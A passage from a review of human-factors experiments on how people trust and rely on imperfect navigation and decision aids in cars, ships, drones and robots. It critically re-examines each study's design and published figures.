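The Battelle drivers rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 after every link, which gives a much more detailed record than a questionnaire at the end. Trust fell after inaccurate reports and rose again after accurate ones, though not always to its earlier level. It recovered less in the 43% group, which Kantowitz and colleagues attribute to the greater likelihood of errors.

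The order of the errors suggests a simpler explanation.

| Group | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 | Link 6 | Link 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% accurate | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 43% accurate | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

After the first error, the 71% group received three accurate reports in a row. The 43% group received one accurate report and then three wrong ones. Trust may have recovered less in the 43% group only because it had less opportunity to. To find out whether frequent errors do lasting damage, the experimenters would have had to give both groups the same long run of accurate reports afterwards.

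It is also unclear what the ratings measured. Drivers answered the questions by comparing the aid's report for a link with the traffic they had just seen there. A driver who gives 40 after a wrong report and 80 after a right one may be rating each report, while their opinion of the aid as a whole hardly changes.

Trust ratings differed little between harmful and harmless errors. Average trust was 68.8 for harmful errors, where the aid reported light traffic and the driver met a jam, and 71.3 for harmless ones, where the aid reported heavy traffic and the road was clear. The difference was not significant. An unexpected jam took half of a driver's remaining money, so a larger difference would be expected if trust depended on consequences. Trust seems to have depended more on whether the report was correct.

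Kantowitz and colleagues also subtracted each driver's self-confidence from their trust in the aid, so a negative score suggests that the driver would rather decide alone. The average became negative in the 43% group. But the two groups already differed on this measure during the second trip, when both still received perfect information, so the errors may not explain the whole gap. Drivers had to consult the aid before every link, so the experiment could not show whether those with negative scores would have stopped using it.

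### A human or an automated navigator

*The Effects of In-vehicle Automation and Reliability on Driver Situation Awareness* (Ma, 2006) compared wrong directions from a machine with those from a person. Working with David Kaber at North Carolina State University, Ma had twenty people drive a virtual car through a suburb, guided either by a person on a mobile phone or by an automated aid on a separate screen. The directions were 100%, 80% or 60% accurate, depending on the trip. On a fourth trip, drivers used a map while the navigator gave them a telemarketing survey.

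Before driving, participants expected fewer errors from the automated aid than from the human navigator and trusted it more. After it made mistakes, their trust in it fell more sharply than their trust in the human navigator did. This makes sense if people judge a navigator against their expectations, since an error is more surprising from a machine they thought would be nearly perfect. But the difference between the two navigators was a trend that did not reach statistical significance. With 20 drivers divided between the navigators, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

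The comparison also confounds the source of the directions with how they were delivered. A driver can listen to a phone while watching the road but has to look away to read a screen. Drivers may have become impatient with the screen sooner for that reason, regardless of who or what chose the route.

Perfect directions generally improved both driving and situation awareness. Drivers made more errors as the directions became less accurate, and they made the most on the trip with the survey. The survey was itself a distraction, so this result doesn't show that directions with 60% accuracy are better than none. Drivers with a map and no survey might have done better than drivers with inaccurate directions.

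Ma's results are better evidence about trust than about reliance, because the instructions required participants to follow both the traffic signs and the navigator. A driver who obeyed a wrong direction may have believed it or may have been doing what the experimenter asked.

### An illegal left turn

In a simulator study by Kennedy and Bliss (2013), a navigation device gave drivers six spoken directions. The first five were correct, but the sixth told them to turn left at a junction where a sign clearly prohibited it. Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes report in *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance* that 79.5% of the drivers made the turn, and 72.7% of those said they did so because of the device.

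Multiplying the two percentages shows that about 58% of all drivers turned and gave the device as their reason. If everyone who turned answered the question, the only total below 100 that fits both published figures is 83 drivers, of whom 66 turned and 48 gave that reason.

The result resembles reports of real drivers who followed their devices onto closed roads. Earlier work with the capsule simulation also suggests that five correct directions in a row would encourage people to stop checking. But the 79.5% figure does not establish a rate of over-reliance, because each driver faced only one wrong direction. Some people also miss road signs when nobody is giving them directions, and the published summary describes no group that drove the same streets without a device.

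#### Did they see the sign?

Kennedy's (2012) master's thesis, *Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Driving Task*, has the same title as the 2013 paper and used the same final left turn. Kennedy found that 59 of 76 participants (77.6%) did not notice the sign. Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something clearly visible because one's attention is elsewhere. Kennedy tried to vary how busy the drivers were by changing the amount of traffic, but this did not work as intended.

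This finding changes how to interpret the illegal turns, because a driver who sees the sign and turns anyway has chosen to follow the device over the law, while one who never sees it has no reason to doubt the direction. Asking drivers why they turned does not distinguish the two cases, because someone who missed the sign would also say that the device told them to turn left.

If the two percentages came from the same group of drivers, between 1.9% and 22.4% of them noticed the sign and turned anyway. The lower limit is the difference between the 79.5% who turned and the 77.6% who missed the sign, and the upper limit is the share who did not miss it. The samples were probably not identical, but drivers who knowingly ignored the sign are unlikely to account for most of the turns.

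Missing the sign can still be a form of over-reliance if drivers looked less carefully because they had a device. Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues link some failures to notice things with complacency about automation in *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*. They also report that, in the 2013 driving experiment, people who found the task less mentally demanding were more likely to miss the sign. This is consistent with drivers relaxing and leaving the route to the device. However, drivers who noticed the sign had a conflict to resolve, which could have raised their ratings of mental demand afterwards.

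Their own experiment shows how often people miss important things without automation. Sixty non-pilots, in three groups of 20, landed a simulated aircraft. A truck moved onto the runway shortly before the first landing, and another aircraft crossed above the runway before the second.

| Who controlled the aircraft | Missed the truck | Missed the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Automation controlled path and speed | 85% | 45% |
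| Person controlled path, automation controlled speed | 50% | 35% |
| Person controlled both | 75% | 70% |

People flying entirely by hand missed the truck nearly as often as those who only watched the automation. If sign-reading works similarly, a driver without a device might also have missed the no-left-turn sign. But the people with full automation improved most on the second landing, after questions about the first had alerted them to what they might have missed. They evidently had spare attention that they had not been using, as one would expect from complacency.

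Directions may also affect what a driver looks for. Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, describes an experiment by Most and Astur in which drivers followed either blue or yellow arrows through a simulated city. At one junction, a motorcycle turned in front of them. When it was the same colour as their arrows, 7% of drivers hit it, compared with 36% when it was not. The drivers were searching for a particular colour, and the collisions may have had nothing to do with their trust in the arrows. A driver told to turn left may similarly look for the turn and overlook the sign beside it.

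Researchers could use an eye tracker to identify drivers who never looked towards the sign, but not to confirm that the others had noticed it. Kennedy reviews several studies in which people who missed an unexpected object had looked at it for about as long as people who noticed it. In one study, those who missed it had looked at it for an average of one second.

Researchers therefore rely on asking people afterwards. Forgetting does not seem to be a serious problem, since a 30-second delay in an early experiment did not change how many people reported the unexpected event. Embarrassment may be a bigger problem in driving studies, because a person who has just made an illegal turn has a reason to say they never saw the sign.

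The most useful addition to the left-turn experiment would be a group who memorized the same six directions from a sheet of paper. If they missed the sign as often as the drivers who used the device, the device would not be the cause. If they missed it less often, the device would have reduced its users' attention to the road, even though none of those users had consciously chosen it over the sign.

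#### When drivers know about the conflict

Large and Burnett (2014), in *The effect of different navigation voices on trust and attention*, also made a device contradict the road signs. Near the end of a simulated drive, signs directed 29 experienced drivers left while the device told them to turn right. Twenty-two followed the device. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Trustworthy Is The Voice of Your GPS?*, eight of them said they had not seen the sign, although the researchers had made it highly visible.

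The other 14 drivers who followed the device did not claim to have missed the sign, so here many drivers do seem to have knowingly preferred the device. But turning right was not illegal, and drivers had no clear evidence that the device was wrong, since a navigation device may give a better route than the signs do. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of reliance on the device than of over-reliance.

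The device used one of two male voices, one of which people in an earlier survey had rated more trustworthy than the other. Most of the 22 drivers who followed the device had heard the more trustworthy voice. Drivers who followed that voice were more confident in their choice, while drivers who heard the less trustworthy voice were more confident when they ignored it and followed the signs. The directions were equally good with both voices, so any trust that came from the voice was unrelated to accuracy. The study had only 29 drivers, however, so a larger one is needed to test whether the voice affects which directions drivers follow.

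### A reliability that nobody experienced

Experimenters often tell participants how reliable an aid is, assuming that this will affect how they use it. Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes tested this with 41 undergraduates, who played ambulance drivers collecting three patients and returning to the hospital. Each student drove the route twice. Before one run the experimenters said that the navigation device was 75% reliable, and before the other they said 95%. The order varied between students.

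The students first spent 12 minutes studying the best route, using maps and pictures of the important junctions, so they could recognize a direction that departed from it. The fastest and most efficient driver who kept to the rules would win $50. The researchers predicted that students would follow the device more often when they believed it was more reliable.

| Measure | Told 75% | Told 95% | First run | Second run |
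|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (seconds) | 510 | 483 | 551 | 442 |
| Average time stopped (seconds) | 71 | 68 | 94 | 45 |
| Average distance (feet) | 12,045 | 10,982 | 11,935 | 11,092 |
| Runs over the time limit (of 41) | 13 | 8 | 15 | 6 |

The stated reliability had no significant effect on any measure, but practice did. On their second run, students were faster, stopped for less time and completed more of the task, though the distance they drove did not change significantly.

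The students never experienced the difference between 75% and 95% reliability. In both runs, the fourth direction departed from the route they had studied but still led to another route on which they could complete the task. They had to choose a road at 18 points, so if all the other directions were correct, the device matched the studied route 94% of the time, whichever figure the students had heard. A device with 75% reliability would have given four or five wrong directions.

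By the end, a student who kept count would have had little reason to believe the lower figure of 75%. A device that is right 95% of the time is about 11 times as likely to make exactly one error in 18 directions as a device that is right 75% of the time. After four directions, however, the device had been correct three times, so the lower figure would have looked exactly right.

The published account also conflicts on what the students heard. The method section mentions a single deviation, but the discussion describes directions that were wrong throughout the first run and "only occasionally correct" after the early error. Both descriptions could be true if the recorded directions continued along the alternative route after a student had returned to the studied one. In that case, the device's apparent reliability would have depended on whether the student obeyed the fourth direction. Students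 who obeyed it would have found the device reliable from then on, while those who rejected it would have heard one useless direction after another.

Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes believe that students learned in the first run that the device was unreliable, and so ignored it sooner in the second. This is possible, but none of their measures records whether a student obeyed a direction. Most people would get faster by driving the same streets twice in an unfamiliar simulator, even if the device had been silent.

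The lack of an effect is also uncertain, because the experiment cannot rule out a large one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average time runs from 61 seconds slower to 114 seconds faster when students believed the device was 95% reliable. A saving of nearly two minutes would be large on a drive of about eight minutes.

The recorded times have another problem. The limit was 950 seconds, and 15 students exceeded it on the first run. If the researchers had recorded 950 seconds for each of them, the published average would require a standard deviation of at least 303 seconds, but they report 237. The second run has the same problem. Some unfinished runs must therefore have shorter recorded times, perhaps because they ended early for another reason, so a student who gave up quickly could be mistaken for a fast driver.

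To separate the effect of an aid's stated accuracy from that of the accuracy drivers observe, an experimenter would need four groups. The experimenter would tell two groups that the device is right 75% of the time and the other two that it is right 95% of the time. In each pair, one group's device would actually be right 75% of the time and the other's 95%. Recording each turn drivers take would then show how many wrong directions it takes before they stop believing the stated accuracy.

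### Wrong directions on a route the driver knows

The ambulance drivers had studied their route, but the experiment did not measure how much they relied on memory rather than the device. *Feedback and Direction Sources Influence Navigation Decision Making on Experienced Routes* (2019) examines this more directly. In its first experiment, 53 undergraduates used arrow keys to travel through pictures of roads, with no steering or traffic. They followed each route three times to learn it. On the fourth trip, a simulated GPS gave a direction at every junction, and half of its directions were wrong.

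Some participants saw the correct turn after each choice, and the others got no feedback. Those without feedback made the correct turn 87% of the time when the GPS was right and 52% of the time when it was wrong. For those with feedback, accuracy did not differ significantly between right and wrong GPS directions.

The published averages imply that participants with feedback made the correct turn about 70% of the time, whether the GPS was right or wrong. They did better than participants without feedback when the GPS was wrong and worse when it was right, so both groups were correct about 70% of the time overall. Feedback seems to have taught people to ignore the GPS without making them better at finding the way. Ignoring it was reasonable because a GPS that is wrong at half the junctions is of little use, but a more accurate one would have been worth following.

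Participants without feedback often seem to have sensed that something was wrong. They took 912 milliseconds to choose when the GPS was wrong and 760 when it was right, which suggests that some hesitated before following it. Wrong directions also hurt performance more on routes with ten junctions than on routes with six. People probably remembered the longer routes less well and had less confidence in their own answer when the GPS contradicted it.

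Many participants seem to have overestimated how well they knew the routes, however. Before the fourth trip, 50 of the 53 said they had learned the six-junction routes and 43 said the same of the ten-junction routes, but their scores were about 70%. Feedback after each turn could have corrected both this impression and their opinion of the GPS. To find out which changed, an experimenter would have to ask about both after every junction, as the Battelle researchers did.

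## Ships, unmanned vehicles and robots: advice based on sensor data

A driver who doubts a navigation device can look at the road signs. Someone controlling a drone beyond the horizon or navigating a ship in thick fog can check an aid only by reading instruments, and the aid may take its data from the same instruments.

An aid that relies on sensor data can give bad advice because it mishandles accurate data or because the data are wrong. If it leaves a storm out of its calculation, an operator who reads the display carefully can catch the error. But if a sensor reports the storm in the wrong place, an operator who repeats the calculation will reach the same wrong answer as the aid.

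Suppose a sensor points to the wrong one of two routes 10% of the time, and both the aid and the operator read it perfectly. They always agree, so their agreement is no evidence that the route is right, and 10% of the time they are both wrong. If each had a separate sensor with the same error rate, and the errors were independent, they would agree 82% of the time and be wrong in only about 1% of those cases, so agreement would be good evidence. An operator who follows wrong advice because of a shared sensor fault is not over-relying on the aid, since nothing on the display shows that the advice is wrong.

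In *Spatio-Temporal Segmentation of Eye Movements During Complex Decision Making* (2026), participants supervise a drone they see only at the centre of a radar display. Obstacles move down the screen for 6.6 seconds while the participant decides whether the drone should pass to the left or right. After the participant answers, the drone's avoidance system, which is wrong 25% of the time, shows its own choice. Both choices depend on the same obstacle positions.

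Experimenters usually leave sensor faults out of their simulations. They show an accurate display and script the aid's mistakes, so a careful participant has a fair chance of finding them. *Transparent systems, opaque results* names rough seas and faulty position readings as causes of error in real ship aids, but the experimenters programmed the mistakes of its simulated aid.

### Which way to turn the ship

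Wickens, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Nautical Collision Avoidance*, studied how 87 people without an aid balanced three aims when avoiding another ship: keeping a safe distance, staying close to the planned course and obeying the rules of the road. Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*, then added an imperfect aid that recommended which way to turn. They ran two experiments:

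- In the first, the aid considered only safety and recommended the turn that left the greatest distance between the ships.
- In the second, it also considered efficiency and the rules of the road.

The main rule for participants was to turn right and pass behind a ship approaching from the right. They could judge the advice by estimating where the two ships would pass each other and, much more easily, by checking whether the turn obeyed the rule. In both experiments, participants relied heavily on the aid but did not always follow it, and they were more willing to accept a turn that obeyed the rule, even when it reduced the distance between the ships.

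*Transparent systems, opaque results* gives some numbers for the 2020 work and adds two experiments with the same aid, Caskade. In the newer version, Caskade makes its recommendation 16 seconds into each trial, and the participant has 8 seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side. The simulation then runs for another 6 seconds and shows a score for distance, efficiency and obeying the rules.

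Seventy-two psychology students took part in the first of the newer experiments. Caskade recommended a turn on 32 trials and was wrong on four, a reliability of 87.5%. Caskade added up the penalties for all three aims and recommended the turn with the lower total. The experimenters told students that it took the rules into account because they expected students to accept more left turns once they knew there was a reason for breaking the rule.

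*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that they did. The evidence depends on the 2020 figures used for comparison, and the paper contains two sets.

| Recommendations followed | 2020, as given in the introduction | 2020, as given in the results and discussion | Newer experiment, correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 71% | 66% | 72% |
| Right turns | 89% | Not given | 82% |
| Left turns | 63% | 48% | 61% |

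Telling students about the rules may have raised the figure for left turns considerably if the earlier figure was 48%, but not if it was 63%. The two sets of figures may come from the two 2020 experiments, but the paper does not specify which set belongs to which experiment. It also describes the 2020 aid as ignoring the rules, which is true only of the first experiment. Even with the right baseline, this would compare separate studies. A comparison with a second group of students who used the same aid without the explanation would have been much more convincing.

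*Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the 72-student experiment, describes the pattern as underreliance. The students did reject a lot of correct advice, but they had a reason to reject left turns. At sea, the officer on the other ship expects the rule to be followed and may act on that expectation, so a left turn carries a risk that the distance between two symbols on a screen does not measure. The students may also have lost little by rejecting the advice, since *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes Caskade as only slightly better than an unaided person.

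#### Does it help to know how confident the aid is?

In the second of the newer experiments, half of the 56 students also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. Caskade was wrong more often this time, on 8 of its 32 recommended turns. The designers made some problems harder by having left and right turns produce nearly equal distances, and they put the errors in those problems.

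| Difficulty | Turns recommended | Advice correct | Confidence shown | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| High | 12 | 59% | 65–69% | 64.3% |

The confidence figures made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted Caskade. This is not very surprising, because the figures covered a range of about 15 percentage points, while Caskade's real accuracy varied by more than 40. The figures also never fell below 65%, so a student who could not judge the problem had no reason to reject any advice. A confidence figure is useful only to someone who knows how often their own judgement is right on the same kind of problem.

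The researchers expected students to rely on Caskade more when the problem was hard, but students relied on it less. They suggest that students learned from the feedback that Caskade made more mistakes on hard problems. Alternatively, students may have cared less which way they turned, because the choice made the least difference to safety on these problems.

The distances between the ships are harder to explain. When students followed Caskade's wrong advice, the ships passed 56 to 58 pixels apart on average. When students rejected it, the ships came much closer to colliding, passing only about 21 pixels apart. "Wrong" means worse on the combined score, so some wrong turns may have been safer but slower or against the rules. A gap this large could also come from a mistake in the data. Until the cause is known, researchers should not assume that an incorrect acceptance in this task was dangerous.

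Trust and behaviour were more strongly correlated here than in most of the studies Patton reviewed. The correlations were 0.45 in the first of the newer experiments and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second, compared with Patton's average of 0.15. *Transparent systems, opaque results* still calls them relatively low, because even the highest leaves more than half of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

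### What people notice on autopilot

Caskade's users had one other ship to watch and no other task. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023) tested what people on a busier simulated bridge know about their surroundings. Sixteen students took a 75-metre cargo ship through a Danish fjord, once steering by joystick and once on autopilot. Half had a light second task and half had a heavier one, which included remembering a four-digit number for a minute.

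The simulator froze three times on each route, and the students answered questions at the three levels of situation awareness described earlier: perceiving, understanding and predicting. For example, they had to say how many vessels were nearby, how much water was under the keel and how they would change course at the next waypoint.

Awareness was lower on autopilot (p = .0008) and with the heavier second task (p = .019). The autopilot did not make up for the extra work, and awareness was lowest when students had both the autopilot and the heavier task. But with eight people in each workload group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The tests were also one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the expected direction, which makes significance easier to reach.

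Prediction suffered most, but both prediction questions were about the next waypoint. People need to know how far away it is and which way to turn there when they are steering, but not when the ship is on autopilot. These students may have stopped collecting information they no longer needed, rather than lost track of the ship.

The question about nearby vessels is better evidence of a problem, because other ships matter whoever is steering. With the autopilot on, students were less accurate at counting vessels within half a nautical mile, which appeared as red icons on a tablet serving as an electronic chart. They were slightly better at recalling buildings on the shore. One explanation is that they looked out of the window more and at the instruments less. If so, the autopilot reduced the attention to the instruments that an operator needs to check an aid against sensor data.

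Müller-Plath and colleagues describe the comparison as manual against automated route planning and steering, but they set both routes in advance, and only the steering and speed control changed. The autopilot never made a mistake, so the experiment measured awareness and cannot show whether the students would have caught an error.

### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have built a task in which participants can check the aid's advice with arithmetic. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 participants each completed 120 missions. On each mission, they chose which of two vehicles to send to a search area, with advice from an aid called the Recommender.

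Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others can detect it. Lower scores are better, and percentages on the screen show how much each score counts on that mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as thunderstorms. The number beside a symbol changes one of a vehicle's scores only if the symbol lies on that vehicle's path.

The Recommender goes wrong by overlooking a symbol or using the wrong number. For example, a storm on the map may add 14 minutes to a journey while the Recommender adds only 10. The map itself is always right. The two displays that the researchers compared make this mistake visible to different degrees:

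- **Medium transparency.** A bar graph shows the Recommender's final score for each vehicle, so the participant has to redo the sum to find an error.
- **High transparency.** The graph also shows each symbol the Recommender considered and the amount it added or subtracted, so the participant can compare that number with the one on the map.

In terms of the three-level model behind the RoboLeader messages, the high-transparency display adds the third level, projected outcomes.

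The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two displays and to a Recommender with either 65% or 90% reliability. They told participants only that the Recommender was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable. Participants received feedback after each mission.

#### Did the fuller display make up for low reliability?

When the advice was correct, participants with the medium display scored significantly lower if the Recommender was less reliable, but reliability made no significant difference with the high-transparency display. Averaged over both levels of reliability, the score on correct advice was 94% with the high-transparency display and 88% with the medium one. Participants also made correct decisions faster with the high-transparency display (13.5 seconds compared with 18.0). They reported a slightly lower workload with it, but their trust in the Recommender did not change.

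This score is stricter than an acceptance rate. To earn a point, participants had to choose the recommended vehicle and also say correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The researchers describe the lower scores as disuse, or rejecting correct advice, but some of the difference may come from participants who chose the right vehicle but wrongly suspected an error in the information.

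The fuller display did not help people reject wrong advice. The table gives the published rates.

| Reliability | Display | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | High transparency | 76% |
| 90% | High transparency | 65% |
| 90% | Medium transparency | 67% |

Participants therefore accepted between a quarter and a third of the wrong recommendations, although the map contained all the information they needed to reject them. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, at least for participants who had time to do the calculation.

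The drop from 76% to 65% suggests that people with a clear display check it less once the aid has proved dependable. The evidence is modest. The drop was significant in a planned comparison (p = .02), but the test of whether reliability's effect differed between the two displays was not (p = .12). The 90% group also saw very few errors, at most 12 wrong recommendations each. The number may be lower because the researchers counted a mission as unreliable whenever the information was wrong, even if the recommended vehicle was still the better one.

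Ninety of the 120 missions were identical for everyone. When the researchers analysed only those missions, they found the same effects, so differences in mission difficulty do not explain the results.

#### Later experiments with the same task

The 193-participant study had no group that worked without recommendations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no graph, one saw the medium version and one saw the high version.

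Students chose faster and more accurately with recommendations. But they became worse at telling whether the information on the display was accurate, apparently because they looked less closely at the data. The extra information significantly improved their choices only when they also received a recommendation.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested whether showing the Recommender's confidence helped 131 students, who each completed 200 missions. As with Caskade, showing confidence did not help, but the fuller display improved accuracy.

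Participants do not necessarily want the fuller display. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, they could choose it for each mission without losing time, and did so on 41% of missions across two experiments with 73 and 88 people. Thirty-three of the 161 never chose it. In the first experiment, people chose it for missions they had rated as harder, which makes sense if they could tell which ones were hard. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

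The same paper combines six experiments from the Western Australian group. On average, the fuller display led people to accept more correct advice and made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general, but it did not lead them to reject more wrong advice. This gives designers a reason to show an aid's calculations if they want people to use a good aid, but much less evidence that showing them helps people catch its mistakes.

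In all these experiments the map was accurate, so the calculations could reveal an error. If a sensor had put the storm on the wrong path, the symbol and number on the graph would still have matched the map, and the fuller display would have made the bad advice look well supported.

### A robot that leaves the planned route

In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) tested a similar situation, although they were mainly interested in trust. Eighty-two participants, mostly university students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to collect supplies from a helicopter. They had to arrive on time and, on the way, count coloured barrels that might be bombs.

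Participants learned the planned route, which crossed a river by a bridge, from a video and a training mission. On the second mission the robot turned off early. The river was out of sight at that point, so participants could not see why. The robot gave half of them no messages throughout, while it gave the others regular updates and explained that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up.

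Participants rated the robot's ability, honesty and goodwill on a seven-point scale at four moments in the mission. Ratings fell when the robot turned without explanation and stayed steady when it explained itself. The gap between the two groups was 1.2 points immediately after the turn, 1.0 before the outcome and 0.8 after it. The explanations did not raise workload or affect how well participants counted the barrels.

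The outcome also had a large effect on how participants rated the robot. Half the participants in each group learned that they had crossed the dry riverbed and arrived two minutes early. The rest learned that the riverbed had not dried out completely and that quicksand had blocked the way, so they missed the helicopter. At the end, those who succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those who failed. Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to reduce the drop in ratings after a failure, but ratings fell about as much with an explanation as without one.

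In the failed missions, the robot's explanation was wrong about the one fact that mattered, but it still kept trust steady. Before the outcome, trust did not differ significantly between participants who had received a good explanation and those who had received a bad one. Participants could hardly have told good explanations from bad ones, because at the turn the robot was their only source of information about the river. Steady trust is desirable if the robot is right, but here the explanation maintained trust even when the robot was wrong. The result therefore does not show better calibration, although Kox and colleagues present explanations partly as a way to achieve it.

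One robot explained itself aloud, while the other was silent. Kox and colleagues argue that speech alone cannot account for the result, because the updates made no difference during training, when everything went to plan. This is reasonable, but people may need to hear something only when a robot does something unexpected. A third group, in which the robot announced the turn without giving a reason, would show whether the reason mattered.

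Participants also could not choose the route. They had to stay close to the robot, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance. Letting them leave the robot and head for the bridge would make it a proper routing task and show how much a drop of about one point on a questionnaire changes what people do.

### False alarms and missed obstacles

An aid that uses sensor data can give a false alarm, warning of an obstacle that isn't there, or miss a real one. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compared these two errors in a task where 68 participants monitored a drone with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. According to slides by team member Yamani (*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, 2025), the aids were either 100% or 70% reliable, and the 70% reliable aids included one prone to false alarms and one prone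 to misses.

Misses and false alarms lowered trust by similar amounts but changed behaviour in opposite ways. Participants acted on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and accepted the absence of a warning more often when it was prone to false alarms. Researchers who study warnings call the first behaviour compliance and the second reliance, though "reliance" usually has a broader meaning elsewhere.

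This pattern makes sense. Imagine 100 moments, 50 of them with an obstacle ahead, and an aid that makes 30 errors:

- If all 30 are false alarms, the aid gives 80 warnings, of which 50 are right, and all 20 of its silences are right.
- If all 30 are misses, it gives 20 warnings, all of them right, and only 50 of its 80 silences are right.

Both aids are 70% reliable, but participants should doubt one when it gives a warning and the other when it doesn't. Neither a single trust score nor a single reliability figure can express this difference. Yamani concedes that error rates of about 30% are unrealistically high. With a more reliable aid, participants would see few false alarms or misses and would take longer to learn which to expect.

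In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had participants monitor two drones at once. When one was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. This was an error in the experiment, but whether it would be one with real drones depends on the equipment. If both drones use the same type of sensor or the same positioning signal, a failure in one is a good reason to doubt the other, and an operator who judged each drone only on its own record would notice a shared fault too late.

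## How danger is simulated and what it does to reliance

In most of the experiments described so far, participants who followed bad advice lost points, a few dollars or nothing. This is awkward for research on trust, because Lee and See's definition of trust requires the person to be vulnerable. Someone with nothing to lose may follow an aid they distrust because it is less work. Some researchers have therefore tried to make mistakes feel as if they could lead to harm or serious loss. Participants in these studies usually relied less on the aid, but their trust often did not change.

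### Stories, losses and virtual falls

Risk is usually defined as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and an experimenter can raise either one. The easiest way is to tell a story. Convoy Leader does this with bombs and enemy territory, and Perkins and colleagues (2010) did it with road hazards in a route-planning task. Participants learn from the story what a real driver or commander would fear, and cooperative ones can act accordingly. But the story rarely frightens them, and some RoboLeader participants fell asleep.

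Another way is to threaten participants with a loss. Chancey and colleagues (2017) told some participants that poor performance would extend the session without extra pay. Others have put part of the participants' fee at stake. These losses are real to the person but small, and money may make people work harder at everything, including parts of the task unrelated to the aid. Researchers also tend to pay everyone in full at the end, for fairness, so the method depends on participants believing a false threat.

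Virtual reality comes closer to physical danger. Hoesterey and Onnasch put participants on a virtual ramp high above the ground, where a mistake can make them fall. Earlier research found that virtual heights produce physical and psychological reactions similar to those at real heights, even though people know the drop is not real. The limits are mainly ethical. Participants must be free to take off the headset, and researchers have to turn away people with a severe fear of heights, who would feel the danger most.

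Whatever the method, the experimenter needs to ask participants how risky the task felt. Otherwise, if reliance does not change, the experimenter cannot tell whether danger has no effect or participants never felt any. Sato et al. (2020) threatened some participants with having to repeat the experiment. These participants reported considerably more risk than the others, but overall they trusted the aid about as much. They trusted it slightly more only when their workload was high.

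Asking participants about risk only once, at the end, is not enough, because their sense of risk fades during the experiment. Hoesterey and Onnasch's participants rated the high ramp as less risky by the last block of trials than after the first, although its height had not changed.

### Danger on the road and doubt about the aid

Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker argue that people need trust only when they face risk or believe they do. Their model separates situational risk (the perceived risk of the situation) from relational risk (the perceived risk of depending on the aid), a distinction discussed earlier for Convoy Leader. It treats each as a separate influence on trust, and adds each person's general willingness to take risks.

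The two kinds of risk can push reliance in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that an aid picks the safer of two roads 80% of the time, and a driver who ignores it picks the safer road 75% of the time.

- **The stakes rise.** The driver should follow the aid whether a mistake costs ten minutes or a life, because a larger loss makes both options worse in the same proportion.
- **The driver's own judgement gets worse.** Fog lowers the driver's success rate to 60% but does not affect the aid, which uses radar. The aid's advantage grows from 5 to 20 percentage points, so the driver has more reason to rely on it.
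- **The aid gets worse.** The aid uses a camera instead, and the fog lowers its success rate to 55%. The driver should now decide alone.

Higher stakes should still make the driver check more, as in the worked example at the start. A driver who does so, and otherwise follows the aid as before, is responding sensibly.

Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, varied the two kinds of risk separately. Thirty-six people supervised a simulated car that could keep its lane and speed but could not steer around a stopped vehicle. A voice warned them of each stopped vehicle and told them whether to take control. The researchers raised the risk of depending on the car by making three of every ten warnings false alarms, and raised the risk of the situation by adding fog.

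In preliminary results from 27 of the participants, trust fell when the warnings were unreliable and hardly changed in the fog. Petersen and colleagues had suggested that outside danger might increase trust and reliance, because people who feel vulnerable look for something to depend on. The preliminary results do not support the suggestion about trust, and they do not include reliance.

The fog also made the warnings harder to check. In clear weather drivers could see a stopped vehicle 14 seconds before reaching it, about six seconds before the warning. In fog they could see it only seven seconds ahead, at about the moment the warning played. If drivers relied more on the warnings in fog, it could be because they felt more vulnerable or simply because they could not see as far.

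Participants do not separate the risk of depending on automation from the risk of the situation. In *No Risk No Trust* (2019), drivers of a simulated automated car saw the least risk in depending on it when they had heard that it was highly reliable and were also driving in a low-risk situation. Although quiet traffic is not evidence that a car is well made, a driver may reasonably think that automation copes better with an empty road than a crowded one, in which case a more dangerous situation does make the car riskier to depend on.

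### Hazards on the route and money at stake

Perkins and colleagues found that participants relied less on the route planner when the story described greater hazards. Their study is one of the few risk experiments that used a routing task, but it may have the same weakness as Convoy Leader. If the hazards lay on the suggested route, participants may have rejected the route without trusting the planner any less.

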